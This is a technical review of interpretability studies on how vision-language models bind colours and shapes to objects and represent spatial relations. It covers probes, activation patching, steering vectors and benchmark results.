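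Their pictures showed three objects with different colours and shapes. The model had to count the shapes with a given attribute, say whether any shape had it, or name the shape on one side of another. The researchers then used a linear probe on an object's tokens to predict whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probe's accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. Without the question, or with a description of all the objects in its place, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

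To find out whether the model uses this information, Song and colleagues compared the same object under two questions. A red heart is relevant to "How many shapes are red?" but not to "How many shapes are blue?". The difference between the heart's activations under the two questions, averaged over many such cases, gives a vector that marks an object as relevant. Adding or subtracting this vector should have a different effect in each task:

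- Counting: if the picture has one green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross should raise the count of green shapes to two, and subtracting it from the green shape should lower the count to zero.
- Yes or no: adding the vector to a square should make the model report a circle when there is none, and subtracting it from the only circle should make the model deny that there is one.
- Location: adding the vector to the object on the right and subtracting it from the one on the left should make the model name the object on the right when the question asks about the left.

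On questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly, the interventions worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, although the location vector did poorly on counting. Vectors from pictures of plain shapes also worked on COCO photographs.

Some of these changes are weaker evidence because a large random vector can also turn a one into a zero or a "yes" into a "no", probably by damaging the object's representation. The researchers therefore limited the strength of all the vectors. Such damage less easily explains why the model counts a blue cross as green. The vector is an average over many attributes and doesn't stand for green in particular, so later layers must rely partly on the mark of relevance instead of checking the colour again. The lower success rate for counting suggests that counting also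 depends on something else.

The question also affects how strongly an object's tokens encode its attributes. Song and colleagues computed a direction for each colour and shape from pictures without any text. Telling the model to focus on shape moved an object's tokens further along the direction for its shape, and likewise for colour. Asking about the object to the left of a blue square strengthened the encoding of both that object's colour and its shape. This happened in late layers, after the probe could already detect that the object was relevant.

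Stopping updates to the relevant object's tokens partway through the model weakened the model's preference for the correct answer over the other object's attribute, even when the updates stopped only in the last layers. But this intervention blocks every later change to those tokens, so the weaker preference may not be due to the missing amplification alone.

### From a word to a location to a colour

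When the image comes before the text, the model can't mark the square in advance and has to find it from the text. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced how Qwen2-VL-7B does this. In their main task, the model receives a picture of coloured shapes and a caption that describes all but one of them, and has to describe the remaining one.

The model produces its answer at the last word of the caption. In pictures with six objects, activations at that word formed groups by the missing object's location around layers 19 and 20, whatever the object looked like. Around layers 23 to 27, they formed groups by its colour and shape. The model therefore seems to compute a *position ID*, a vector that identifies the object by its location, and to use it to look up the object's features.

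Patching individual attention heads can separate these two steps. Suppose the picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue". Assouel and colleagues took the outputs of heads from runs on two kinds of altered picture:

- The square and the circle trade places. The missing circle is now on the left, so a head that computes the position ID outputs "left". In the original picture, the red square is on the left, so patching in this output should make the model answer "red". A head that fetches the colour outputs "blue" for both pictures, so patching it should change nothing.
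- A green triangle takes the circle's place. The missing object is still on the right, so patching a position head should change nothing, but patching a head that fetches the colour should make the model answer "green".

The patching score measures how far the model's preference moves towards the predicted answer:

s = (M′(new) − M′(old)) − (M(new) − M(old)),

where M is the model's score for an answer in the ordinary run and M′ is its score in the patched run. If "blue" scores 9 and "red" scores 4 in the ordinary run, and patching changes these to 7 and 8, then s = (8 − 7) − (4 − 9) = 6. A head with no effect gets 0.

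The heads that scored high in the first test were mostly in layers 18 to 21, and those that scored high in the second were mostly in layers 21 to 27. Their attention patterns fit these roles. The *position ID heads* attend mainly to the words for the object the caption has just described. The model needs this information to determine which object comes next. The *feature retrieval heads* attend to the image tokens of the object the model is about to describe. A third group of heads, mostly in layers 15 to 17, connects words in the caption to the image tokens they describe.

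For the question about the square's colour, the whole process would be:

1. The token for "square" attends to image tokens that match the word and copies their position ID.
2. At the last word of the question, position ID heads pick up this ID.
3. Feature retrieval heads use the ID to attend to the image tokens at that location and copy their colour.
4. The model produces "red".

Assouel and colleagues located the heads with captions, so applying step 2 to colour questions is an extrapolation. They tested step 3 directly on such questions, using four objects in a 2-by-2 grid. If retrieval heads select image tokens by location, the keys of those tokens must contain a position ID. The researchers averaged the difference *D* between the keys at place B and those at place A over many pictures, so that the influence of particular objects should cancel out. They then swapped the position IDs:

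new key at A = key at A + D, new key at B = key at B − D.

Suppose the position part of the key is (1, 0) for the red square and (0, 1) for the blue circle. A query of (1, 0) selects the square, because its dot product is 1 with the square's key and 0 with the circle's. *D* is (−1, 1), so the swap gives the square (0, 1) and the circle (1, 0). The same query now selects the circle, and the head copies "blue".

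When the researchers applied the real swap in layers 21 to 28, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the two locations. The swap was much less effective before layer 21. It was also less effective when applied in every layer, perhaps because that disrupts the steps that find the object. This is strong evidence that the model retrieves colours by location, at least for well-separated shapes in a regular grid.

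Other models probably arrange these steps differently. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that very few heads mediate object naming, and that these heads are in early to middle layers in LLaVA and in middle to late layers in InternVL. Yet *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that removing any single head from LLaVA-1.5-7B rarely had a significant effect on the answer. Both findings can be true if other heads compensate when one is missing but not when one supplies the wrong information. A short list of important heads therefore doesn't fully explain how the model finds an answer.

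### When objects share colours and shapes

Qwen2-VL-7B makes more mistakes when many objects share a colour or a shape. Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs are weaker in such pictures, both at the words that describe objects and at the position where the model answers. To test whether this causes the mistakes, they replaced the activation at the last word in layer 18 with an average from pictures of more distinct objects in which the missing object was in the same place. The table gives accuracy at describing the missing object:

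| Grid | More distinct objects | Objects sharing features | Sharing features, activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 by 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement closes about half the gap in both grids. It also supplies the right object's position, so it would help whether the original position ID was too weak or pointed to the wrong object. In either case, some of the mistakes arise before the model retrieves any colour. But the model still fails 30% of the time in the larger grid with the replacement, so degraded position IDs can't explain all the mistakes. Assouel and colleagues don't know why the IDs degrade.

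*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) traces errors to overlap between the vectors that represent different objects. Suppose the vectors for red, blue, square and circle have length 1 and are perpendicular, and an object's vector is the sum of its colour and shape vectors. A search for a red square then gives a dot product of 2 with a red square and 1 with either a red circle or a blue square. If a model sums these dot products over the picture, a red circle and a blue square together also score 2, so the model would report a red square that isn't there.

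Savietto and colleagues first checked that their vectors affect what a model reports. For each colour, they averaged the activations of image tokens showing it, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. To turn red into blue, they changed every image token *h* as follows:

h′ = h − (h · v(red)) v(red) + (h · v(red)) v(blue).

A token with a red component of 3 loses 3 units of red and gains 3 of blue, while a token with no red component stays the same, so the method doesn't need a separate setting for steering strength. On 60 photographs, it changed the model's answer to the new colour 84.7% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL, 88.4% for InternVL2.5 and 95.7% for Gemma 3. Directions from trained probes, which often steer badly, did so only 3.7%, 61.1% and 3.7% of the time, in the same order.

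The researchers then used vectors for whole objects, such as "red square", to try to make each model report one object in a picture as another. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. Attempts succeeded 78.1% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL and 75.3% with Gemma 3, but only 35.9% with InternVL2.5.

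The overlap between these vectors also correlated with errors in a search task with 2 to 40 shapes. For each picture, Savietto and colleagues took the highest cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of any other object. As this similarity rose, accuracy fell because the models missed targets that were present (correlations of −0.90 to −0.97) and reported targets that were absent (−0.69 to −0.88).

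These correlations don't settle whether overlap between objects' vectors causes mistakes. They come from averages over groups of pictures, which removes much of the variation between individual trials. Pictures with more shapes are also more likely to contain a close match, so some of the effect may come from the number of objects. Most importantly, two objects' vectors are more similar whenever the objects share a colour or a shape, and any plausible account predicts more errors in that case. The steering tests show that the vectors influence the answer, but not that their overlap causes mistakes. Testing that would require reducing the overlap and checking whether mistakes become less frequent.

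A second experiment comes closer to separating overlap from shared features, because it varies only hue. Savietto and colleagues computed vectors for 100 hues and found that the vectors form a closed curve, with the greens close together. They then asked a model which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was most similar to a given colour. Similarity between the vectors correlated with the model's confidence at 0.78 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for similarity on the colour wheel, but both measures predicted the model's choice about equally well.

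### Attending to one object at a time

Overlap and weak position IDs may be two stages of the same failure. If "green T" partly matches a green L, attention may go 60% to the T in row 1 and 40% to the L in row 4. The weighted average of the two positions is row 2.2, but neither object is there. Position IDs may not average like row numbers, but a mixture of two IDs would still locate the T poorly.

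*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* supports the first half of this explanation. Similarities between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of objects correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if colour and shape contribute separately, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination has its own code. When the model searched for an object, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. The paper doesn't measure how this affects position IDs, so the link to Assouel's results is a conjecture.

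If the interference comes from processing many objects at once, attending to them one by one should help. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* tests this by training models to write the coordinates, colour and shape of each object before answering. In Molmo-7B, which already had similar training, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote the coordinates. Patching in the attention pattern for another object made the model more likely to write that object's coordinates, and the effect was strongest in layer 19.

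The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to search for a target in pictures of 50 objects that contained at most one target. They trained some versions to point first and others to answer directly, and both learned the task almost perfectly. Only the versions that pointed first still worked when the picture contained several copies of the target, which should have made the task easier. After pointing training, the model also attended much less to distractors.

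On counting, the pointing version generalized from pictures with up to 10 objects to pictures with 11 to 15, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts. This comparison is less fair because the direct version never had to give an answer above 10 during training, while the pointing version could continue numbering the objects.

Savietto and colleagues compare VLMs' errors to those people make when they process a picture rapidly. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) complicate this comparison in *HumanVQA*. They gave 20 models and human participants the same visual questions, and showed people the images either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted. Dual encoders' errors overlapped with those of people who had only a glimpse about as much as accuracy alone would predict. VLMs that write text, especially the more accurate ones, made errors more like those of people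 who had time to look. These results concern visual questions in general, so VLMs might still make errors like those of people who had only a glimpse when shown crowded displays of coloured shapes.

### Failing to see and failing to know

A vision-language model can answer a question about a photographed insect wrongly, such as where it is native to, because it didn't recognize the insect or because it doesn't know the fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) separated these two causes for Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, in versions with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

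They first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct species, person or place, and then asked the same question about three wrong ones of the same type. Recognition required a "yes" followed by three "no" answers, which random guessing would produce only 6% of the time. If the model recognized the subject but got the original question wrong, they asked again with the subject's name in the question. The table gives the range of results over the four models, in percent:

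| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognize the subject | 6–26 | 9–23 |
| Recognizes it, but fails even with the name | 51–64 | 37–38 |
| Recognizes it, and succeeds only with the name | 13–21 | 14–21 |
| Succeeds on the original question | at most 21 | at most 35 |

By this test, most failures therefore came after recognition. The test is lenient, since the wrong names were chosen at random from the same type, and a model might distinguish a moth from a beetle without identifying the moth. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass with a representation too coarse to answer the factual question. They also removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank image, so the success rates are lower than they would be on ordinary questions.

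The third row is the most relevant to how VLMs move information. It covers cases where the model recognizes the subject and can produce the fact, but doesn't connect the two. Earlier studies that Vo and colleagues cite attribute this to the model recognizing the subject too late for the layers that recall facts. This would fit Assouel's results, since the retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B are mostly in the last quarter of the network. A model that finds a colour there has enough layers left to name it, but one that identifies a person there may have too few left to recall where that person was born.

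The model's activations also partly predict which failure will occur. Before the model wrote anything, a probe on the last image token was best at predicting whether it would recognize the subject, scoring 86.7 compared with 74.5 for a random predictor. For subjects the model recognized, probing the last eight tokens of the prompt scored 62.7 at predicting whether it would answer correctly, compared with 36.0 for the image token and 29.6 for a random predictor. Probes could barely distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it could recall when given the subject's name.

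### Current models on simple visual questions

Campbell and colleagues documented many of these binding failures in commercial VLMs in 2024. According to Assouel and colleagues, the models in that study had trouble with visual search and describing scenes, especially when there were many objects or the objects shared features. The best models have improved a great deal since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them with pictures. To answer one question, a model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which requires matching colours to the right letters.

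Each question belongs to a group of four similar ones. The strict measure is the probability that a model answers all four correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row:

| Model | Single try, all questions | 16 in a row, vision | 16 in a row, maths and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
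| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 26.1% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 4.1% | 46.5% |

The best current models nearly always answer simple questions about pictures correctly, though most are less reliable on vision than on maths and symbols. GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors tend to recur on the same questions. If they were spread randomly, an accuracy of 97.8% would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but the model got all 16 right in 92.4% of the groups.

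Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to failures of visual perception. The largest groups were errors about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). The two weakest models produced about a third of the wrong answers, so these shares may not describe the best models. Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that made at least one earlier model fail, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use.

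More reasoning before the answer helped much less with vision than with logical deduction. On average, it raised the strict measure by 1.9 points for counting objects and 4.9 for identifying colours, compared with 29.7 for logical deduction. In small models, training to point to each object improved counting, so what a model does while it reasons may matter more than how long it reasons. It is unknown whether weak position IDs or overlapping concepts cause the remaining errors in GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, because testing for these mechanisms requires access to a model's activations.

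## How relations between objects are represented

A relation such as "left of" holds between two objects, so a model can't determine it from one object's patches alone, however well they encode that object's colour and shape. The model has to compare the two objects and, if the relation has a direction, keep track of which is which. Nearly all the research on how networks do this covers either whether objects are the same or whether one is to the left of, to the right of, above or below the other.

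### Same or different

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers to classify whether two objects match in both shape and colour, using 16 shapes and 16 colours. In a harder task, each picture contains two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. The model therefore has to compare the results of two comparisons, which children under six find difficult. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out pictures in both tasks.

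Lepori and colleagues then measured how much each object's patches attend to patches outside it. In the first half of CLIP's layers, most heads connect patches of the same object. Attention to the other object in a pair peaks around layer 5 or 6, and in the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaks after that. They call the attention within objects a perceptual stage and the attention between objects a relational stage. Not every network develops these stages. A transformer trained from scratch on the simple task had almost no heads that stayed within an object, and the original DINO showed no clear transition between the stages on the harder task.

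The perceptual stage seems to store colour and shape separately. When two objects differed only in shape, replacing the shape part of one object's activation with the shape part from another picture made the model answer "same". However, a search trained to make such swaps succeed had identified that part of the activation, so the success is less surprising than it looks.

A fully abstract comparison would work for any colour, including one the model has never seen. To test this, Lepori and colleagues used pictures whose objects differed only in colour and gave both objects the same invented colour vector. The model's answer usually changed to "same" if the invented vector was a sum of vectors for real colours, and sometimes if it was a blend of two. The comparison therefore extends to new values built from familiar ones. Random vectors didn't have this effect, but they are a harsh test because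 pictures may never produce them. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which CLIP transformers fine-tuned on this task did well on unfamiliar kinds of image. Lepori and colleagues found the two stages in realistic rendered scenes as well.

### Left and right in dual encoders

Unlike "same", the relation "left of" depends on the order of the objects, so an embedding that only adds up its objects can't represent it. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) shows how a dual encoder can learn this order. Its pictures are rows of ten pixels, each empty or occupied by a numbered object, with captions like "17 is on the left of 19". After training, the models could match pictures to captions even for objects that had never appeared in a pair during training. Training on more kinds of object helped a great deal, but training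 on more arrangements had little effect.

When the encoders were reduced to a single attention layer with four heads, one head in the image encoder mostly attended to the object on the right, whatever it was, and the other three tended to favour the left. The class token's attention score for an object was mainly the sum of a term that depends on the object and a term that depends on its position. In the head that attended to the right, the position term rose steadily from left to right.

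Suppose object 17 contributes 1.5 to a head's attention score, object 19 contributes 2, and each pixel to the right adds 0.2. With 19 at pixel 3 and 17 at pixel 8, the scores are 2.6 and 3.1, so the head attends more to 17. If the objects trade places, 17 gets 2.1 and 19 gets 3.6, so the head again attends more to the object on the right. In both cases, the image's summary vector receives more information about that object from this head than from the other heads. If the objects were at pixels 3 and 4, the head would attend more to 19 in either order, because the 0.2 added by one pixel is less than the 0.5 difference between the objects' contributions.

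When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the terms that depend on position, the model's accuracy at telling left from right fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. Models that had failed to generalize didn't have this gradient. The experiment shows that CLIP's training method can produce a usable code for left and right, but the conditions were very favourable because every two-object caption stated the relation, which captions on the internet rarely do.

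The real CLIP does much worse. Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, tested it on rendered pictures of two shapes, with five possible labels such as "cube left sphere". Two of the wrong labels named the right shapes in the wrong arrangement. The researchers also tested ViLT, which processes image and text together, and a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 20:

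| Model | Arrangements seen in fine-tuning | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 72.2 | 34.8 |
| ViLT, fine-tuned | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Diffusion classifier, fine-tuned | 34.7 | 38.3 |

A model that recognized both shapes but ignored their arrangement would choose at random among three labels and be right 33% of the time. Fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy on new arrangements was close to this. It picked a label with the wrong shapes only 6% of the time and divided its other answers almost evenly among the three labels with the right shapes. However, the set has only four shapes, and in Yamamoto's experiments a small number of objects also led to poor generalization.

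Pearson and colleagues suggest that CLIP represents "left" and "right" too similarly. In a two-dimensional plot of its text embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "cube left sphere" are the other three captions that combine these shapes with "left" or "right", although only "sphere right cube" means the same thing. Fine-tuning mostly left these clusters in place. However, the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and captions that share most of their words would be close together anyway. A trained readout can also use small differences between embeddings, as Koishigarina and colleagues found for colours. The plot therefore shows that the arrangement has little influence on CLIP's text embeddings, but they may still encode it.

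### Background strips in vision-language models

A VLM could also get left and right from its language model, which receives the image tokens in a fixed order, row by row, and could work out the arrangement from that. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of objects comes from the vision encoder or the language model. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model has to name the colour of, for example, the square to the left of the middle one. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they found the same two steps as Assouel and colleagues, a position ID followed by a colour, but this doesn't show where the position ID comes from.

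Linear probes trained on the squares' image tokens, taken just after the vision encoder, distinguished left, middle and right almost perfectly. When the researchers applied the same probes to the background, the probes gave whole strips of the image the same label, so tokens above and below the left square were also classified as "left".

Cui and colleagues swapped tokens between pictures to test whether the model uses these strips. Suppose one picture shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and another shows blue, green and red. The researchers replace the tokens on the left of the first picture with those from the right of the second, which also contain a red square. They then replace the tokens on the right of the first picture with those from the left of the second, which also contain a blue square. The colours stay where they were, but the red square's tokens now come from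 a picture in which it was on the right, and the blue square's tokens from one in which it was on the left. If the tokens carry information about a square's original position and the model relies on it, the model should now answer "blue" when asked the colour of the square on the left.

Swapping only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer. Swapping them together with their background strips did, whether the researchers made the swap right after the encoder or in any layer up to 24 of the language model's 28. The model evidently relies on information outside the objects, but the two swaps also differ greatly in size. In a picture of 12 by 12 tokens, the smaller swap replaces eight tokens, four for each square, while the larger one replaces two strips, each four columns wide, which cover two thirds of the picture. Randomly disrupting that many tokens might well change the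 answer, but it wouldn't so consistently produce the colour on the opposite side.

The strips come partly from the encoder's position information. Gemma-3-4B's encoder adds a position vector to every patch before the first attention layer, and the strips are already present at that point, when a background patch can't yet contain any information about the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose encoder introduces position only through attention, the strips form over the first five to ten layers.

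To separate a square's place in the picture from its place in the row, Cui and colleagues shifted all three squares so that the rightmost square in one layout was exactly where the leftmost was in the other. By layer 10, a probe trained on both layouts was more than 99% accurate, which would be impossible using coordinates alone. A probe trained on one layout reached at most 10% accuracy on the other in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL. The encoder therefore represents a square's place in both the picture and the row.

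The researchers then removed the encoder's order signal by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's tokens with those of an empty picture. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for squares and to 43% for pictures of everyday objects, where guessing gives 33%. Swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20, which showed that the language model had rebuilt the order and attached it to the objects themselves.

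Four of the five models fit this account reasonably well, although Gemma's encoder seems to contribute little to vertical order. The exception is Pixtral-12B, in which swapping strips had no effect until layer 8, so its language model seems to construct the order itself. Pixtral also answered only 55% to 63% of the questions about the artificial pictures correctly, while the other models got at least 96% right.

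### Amplifying the order signal

If a weak order signal causes mistakes, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on COCO photographs with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked every question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, which guessing achieves 25% of the time. They then added the probes' directions to the image tokens:

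new token = token + α × direction,

where α sets the strength. As a control, they added random directions. The table gives the percentage of failed questions that this corrected:

| How they chose the strength | Qwen2-VL-2B, order | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma-3-4B, order | Gemma-3-4B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for each question | 54.5 | 13.1 | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| One value for all questions | 42.6 | 13.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
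| One value, tested on held-out questions | 34.6 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 11.3 |

The first row gives the paper's main result. It is an upper bound because a question counts as corrected if any of the strengths tried gives the right answer, and choosing that strength requires already knowing the answer. The last row, which combines horizontal and vertical questions, is the fairest estimate, but it covers only 52 questions for Qwen and 62 for Gemma. On Gemma's 41 horizontal questions, the order directions corrected 9 and random directions corrected 7.

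These figures leave out the questions that amplification made worse. When the researchers retested all the questions at one strength, amplification clearly helped only one of the two models. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because amplification corrected 23% of its failures and made 19% of its correct answers wrong.

It is less clear why adding the vector helps. The same vector is added to every image token, so it can't indicate which of two objects is on the left. It might make later layers rely more on the existing order signal. The effect also seems fairly general. Directions from a left-right probe corrected 33% of the failures on above-below questions, almost as many as directions from an above-below probe (35%), although the left-right probe could barely tell above from below. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared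 code for "first" and "second". It could also mean that the directions make the model more sensitive to how objects are arranged in general.

### Mirroring the position code

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed only the position information the encoder receives. In a grid with *W* columns, numbered from 0, they gave each patch in column *w* the position code of column *W* − 1 − *w*. With ten columns, a patch showing a cat in column 2 gets the code for column 7, while its pixels stay the same. If the model takes left and right from this code, it should answer as if the picture were flipped left to right.

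With the change, the model's answer on 383 left-right questions about photographs matched the answer for a truly flipped picture 93.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without the change, the figures were 8.6%, 6.3% and 19.8%.

However, when there are only two options, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the "flipped" one. Shifting the codes by half the grid changed about 80% of the answers that had been right for both the original and the flipped picture. Random rearrangements also changed many answers, but the share changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they preserved it. On a second benchmark with four options (left, right, on and under), mirroring turned 72% to 95% of the left-right answers into their opposites. The half-grid shift also mostly produced opposites,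 whereas random rearrangements rarely did in the Qwen models. These results are good evidence that the answer follows the encoder's position code, but they don't establish whether it depends on the order of the objects or on the half of the picture they are in.

Much of this result follows from the architecture. Apart from the position code, a vision transformer treats a patch in nearly the same way wherever it is, so mirroring the codes is almost like moving the patches. The results for the language model are less predictable. Mirroring its position numbers for image tokens changed at most 2.8% of the answers, and reversing the order of the tokens in each row changed about the same share. Mirroring the position numbers is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL, because it barely alters the computation, but it is not a weak test in InternVL3.

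Both teams therefore find that information about left and right comes mainly from the vision encoder. They differ on how well the language model's own position information works as a backup. After Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the horizontal part of the position code, accuracy on left-right questions fell to about 50%, which is chance. On the few questions that two of the models still answered consistently, mirroring the language model's position information changed about 30% of the answers. This backup may be too weak to help with photographs, even though it partly works for three squares on a plain background.

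### From image tokens to the words of the question

Other researchers locate spatial information in the activations at text tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds "spatial IDs" in the activations at the words for objects, such as "cup", and editing them changes the model's answers, according to later papers that build on it. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one picture but replaced the activations at all the question's words with those from another picture, such as a mirror image, so that the image tokens and the text indicated conflicting answers. When the question was about a relation, the model's answers matched the text 98% of the time on artificial pictures and 91% on photographs. When the question was to name an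 object, they matched the image 100% and 97% of the time.

These findings concern a stage after the vision encoder, so they are consistent with an origin in the encoder. When Salazar and colleagues patched one layer at a time, the relation was determined by the image tokens in early layers and by the words of the question in middle layers.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested the link between the stages directly in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral. Image tokens from a picture in which the two objects had traded places changed the location information at the words for those objects, as well as the answer. Swapping the location vectors at these words, without touching the image, reversed the answer in 75% to 94% of cases at the best layer. The evidence from all these studies suggests the following sequence:

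1. The encoder's position code gives each patch a place.
2. Image tokens, including many in the background, carry the arrangement into the language model.
3. In the middle layers, the words for the two objects take up the places of those objects.
4. The model compares the places and produces the answer at the last word.

Salazar and colleagues found that patching the image tokens has no effect on relations once the text tokens carry them, whereas Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that swapping strips still changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers as late as layer 24. This apparent contradiction probably comes from the type of question. Salazar and colleagues asked for a relation, such as "left", while Cui, Prakash and colleagues asked for a colour. To answer with a colour, the model has to work out the place and then use the retrieval heads to get the colour from the image.

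Studies disagree about how widely the signal is spread. In Cui and Prakash's experiments, patching the strips was enough to reverse the answer. Song, Paperno and Gatt patched both the objects and their strips. Averaged over layers, this reversed only 5% to 34% of the answers, while patching all image tokens reversed 51% to 69%. The two studies used different models and pictures, so it isn't clear whether the strips are special or whether the result depends mainly on how many tokens are replaced.

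Salazar and colleagues also found that a model may use another route when researchers block its usual one. Qwen3-VL normally names objects directly from the image tokens, but it can get the answer through the question's words when it can't access those tokens at the last word. Experiments that remove information can therefore reveal what a model could do rather than what it normally does. This limitation also applies to the order that the language model rebuilt, which appeared only after the researchers removed the encoder's signal.

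Step 4 needs more than the two objects' places, because "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" involve the same two places. Suppose left is −1, right is +1, and the cup is on the left. Subtracting the plate's place from the cup's gives −2, which means "left", but subtracting the cup's place from the plate's gives +2, which means "right". The model must therefore also determine which place to subtract from which.

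Song, Paperno and Gatt found a direction in the models' representations of the object words that distinguishes the object in question from the one it is compared with. Weakening this difference made the models less certain of correct answers, and strengthening it made their answers more consistent when the two objects swapped roles in the question. With the difference strengthened, LLaVA-1.6 answered both questions in such a pair correctly 73.9% of the time, up from 70.6%. The gain is modest, but many errors seem to involve confusing the two roles. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that in 64% to 93% of their models' errors, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. A model could also make this error because it failed to locate one of the objects.

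Within the language model, the preference for the right relation depends heavily on a few attention heads but also needs most of the others. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski destroyed at least 90% of this preference by replacing the outputs of the most influential heads, about 1% of the language model's total, with averages. Keeping only those heads didn't preserve the preference, and the model needed at least 71% of its heads to retain half of it. Patching any single head in the vision encoder had practically no effect. This is consistent with the evidence that the encoder supplies information about left and right, since a signal that many heads carry won't depend on any one of them.

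### Depth, "between" and "holding"

There is much less evidence on other relations. For depth, Stöhr and colleagues found that in Ministral3-3B, six of the ten most influential heads were the same for left-right, above-below and front-behind questions. In Qwen2-VL-2B, Cui, Prakash and colleagues corrected 14 of 20 held-out failures on front-behind questions by amplifying the probes' directions, and 6 of 20 by amplifying random directions. Neither result shows how a model represents depth.

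A model may not need to represent depth to answer questions about it, because objects higher up in a photograph are usually farther away. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses this cue. Mirroring the vertical position code changed 51% of the answers that agreed with the cue and 17% of those that went against it. Randomly rearranging the rows had a similar but weaker effect, and the pattern didn't appear on a second benchmark. The model's use of the cue therefore depends on an intact vertical code, but the experiment doesn't show that mirroring the code reverses the model's depth ordering.

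"Between" involves three objects, so comparing two places isn't enough. Cui, Prakash and colleagues leave it to future work, along with nested relations.

Relations such as "holding" are even harder to study with these methods. Patching can easily use a pair of pictures in which a square and a circle trade places, but a picture of a person holding a dog and one of a dog holding a person differ in almost everything. Benchmarks such as ARO include such relations but test only which caption a model chooses, and the iLens readouts don't identify which object is holding the other. A person can hold a dog on either side, so position doesn't show which one is holding the other, and the code for left and right may reveal very little about how models represent "holding".
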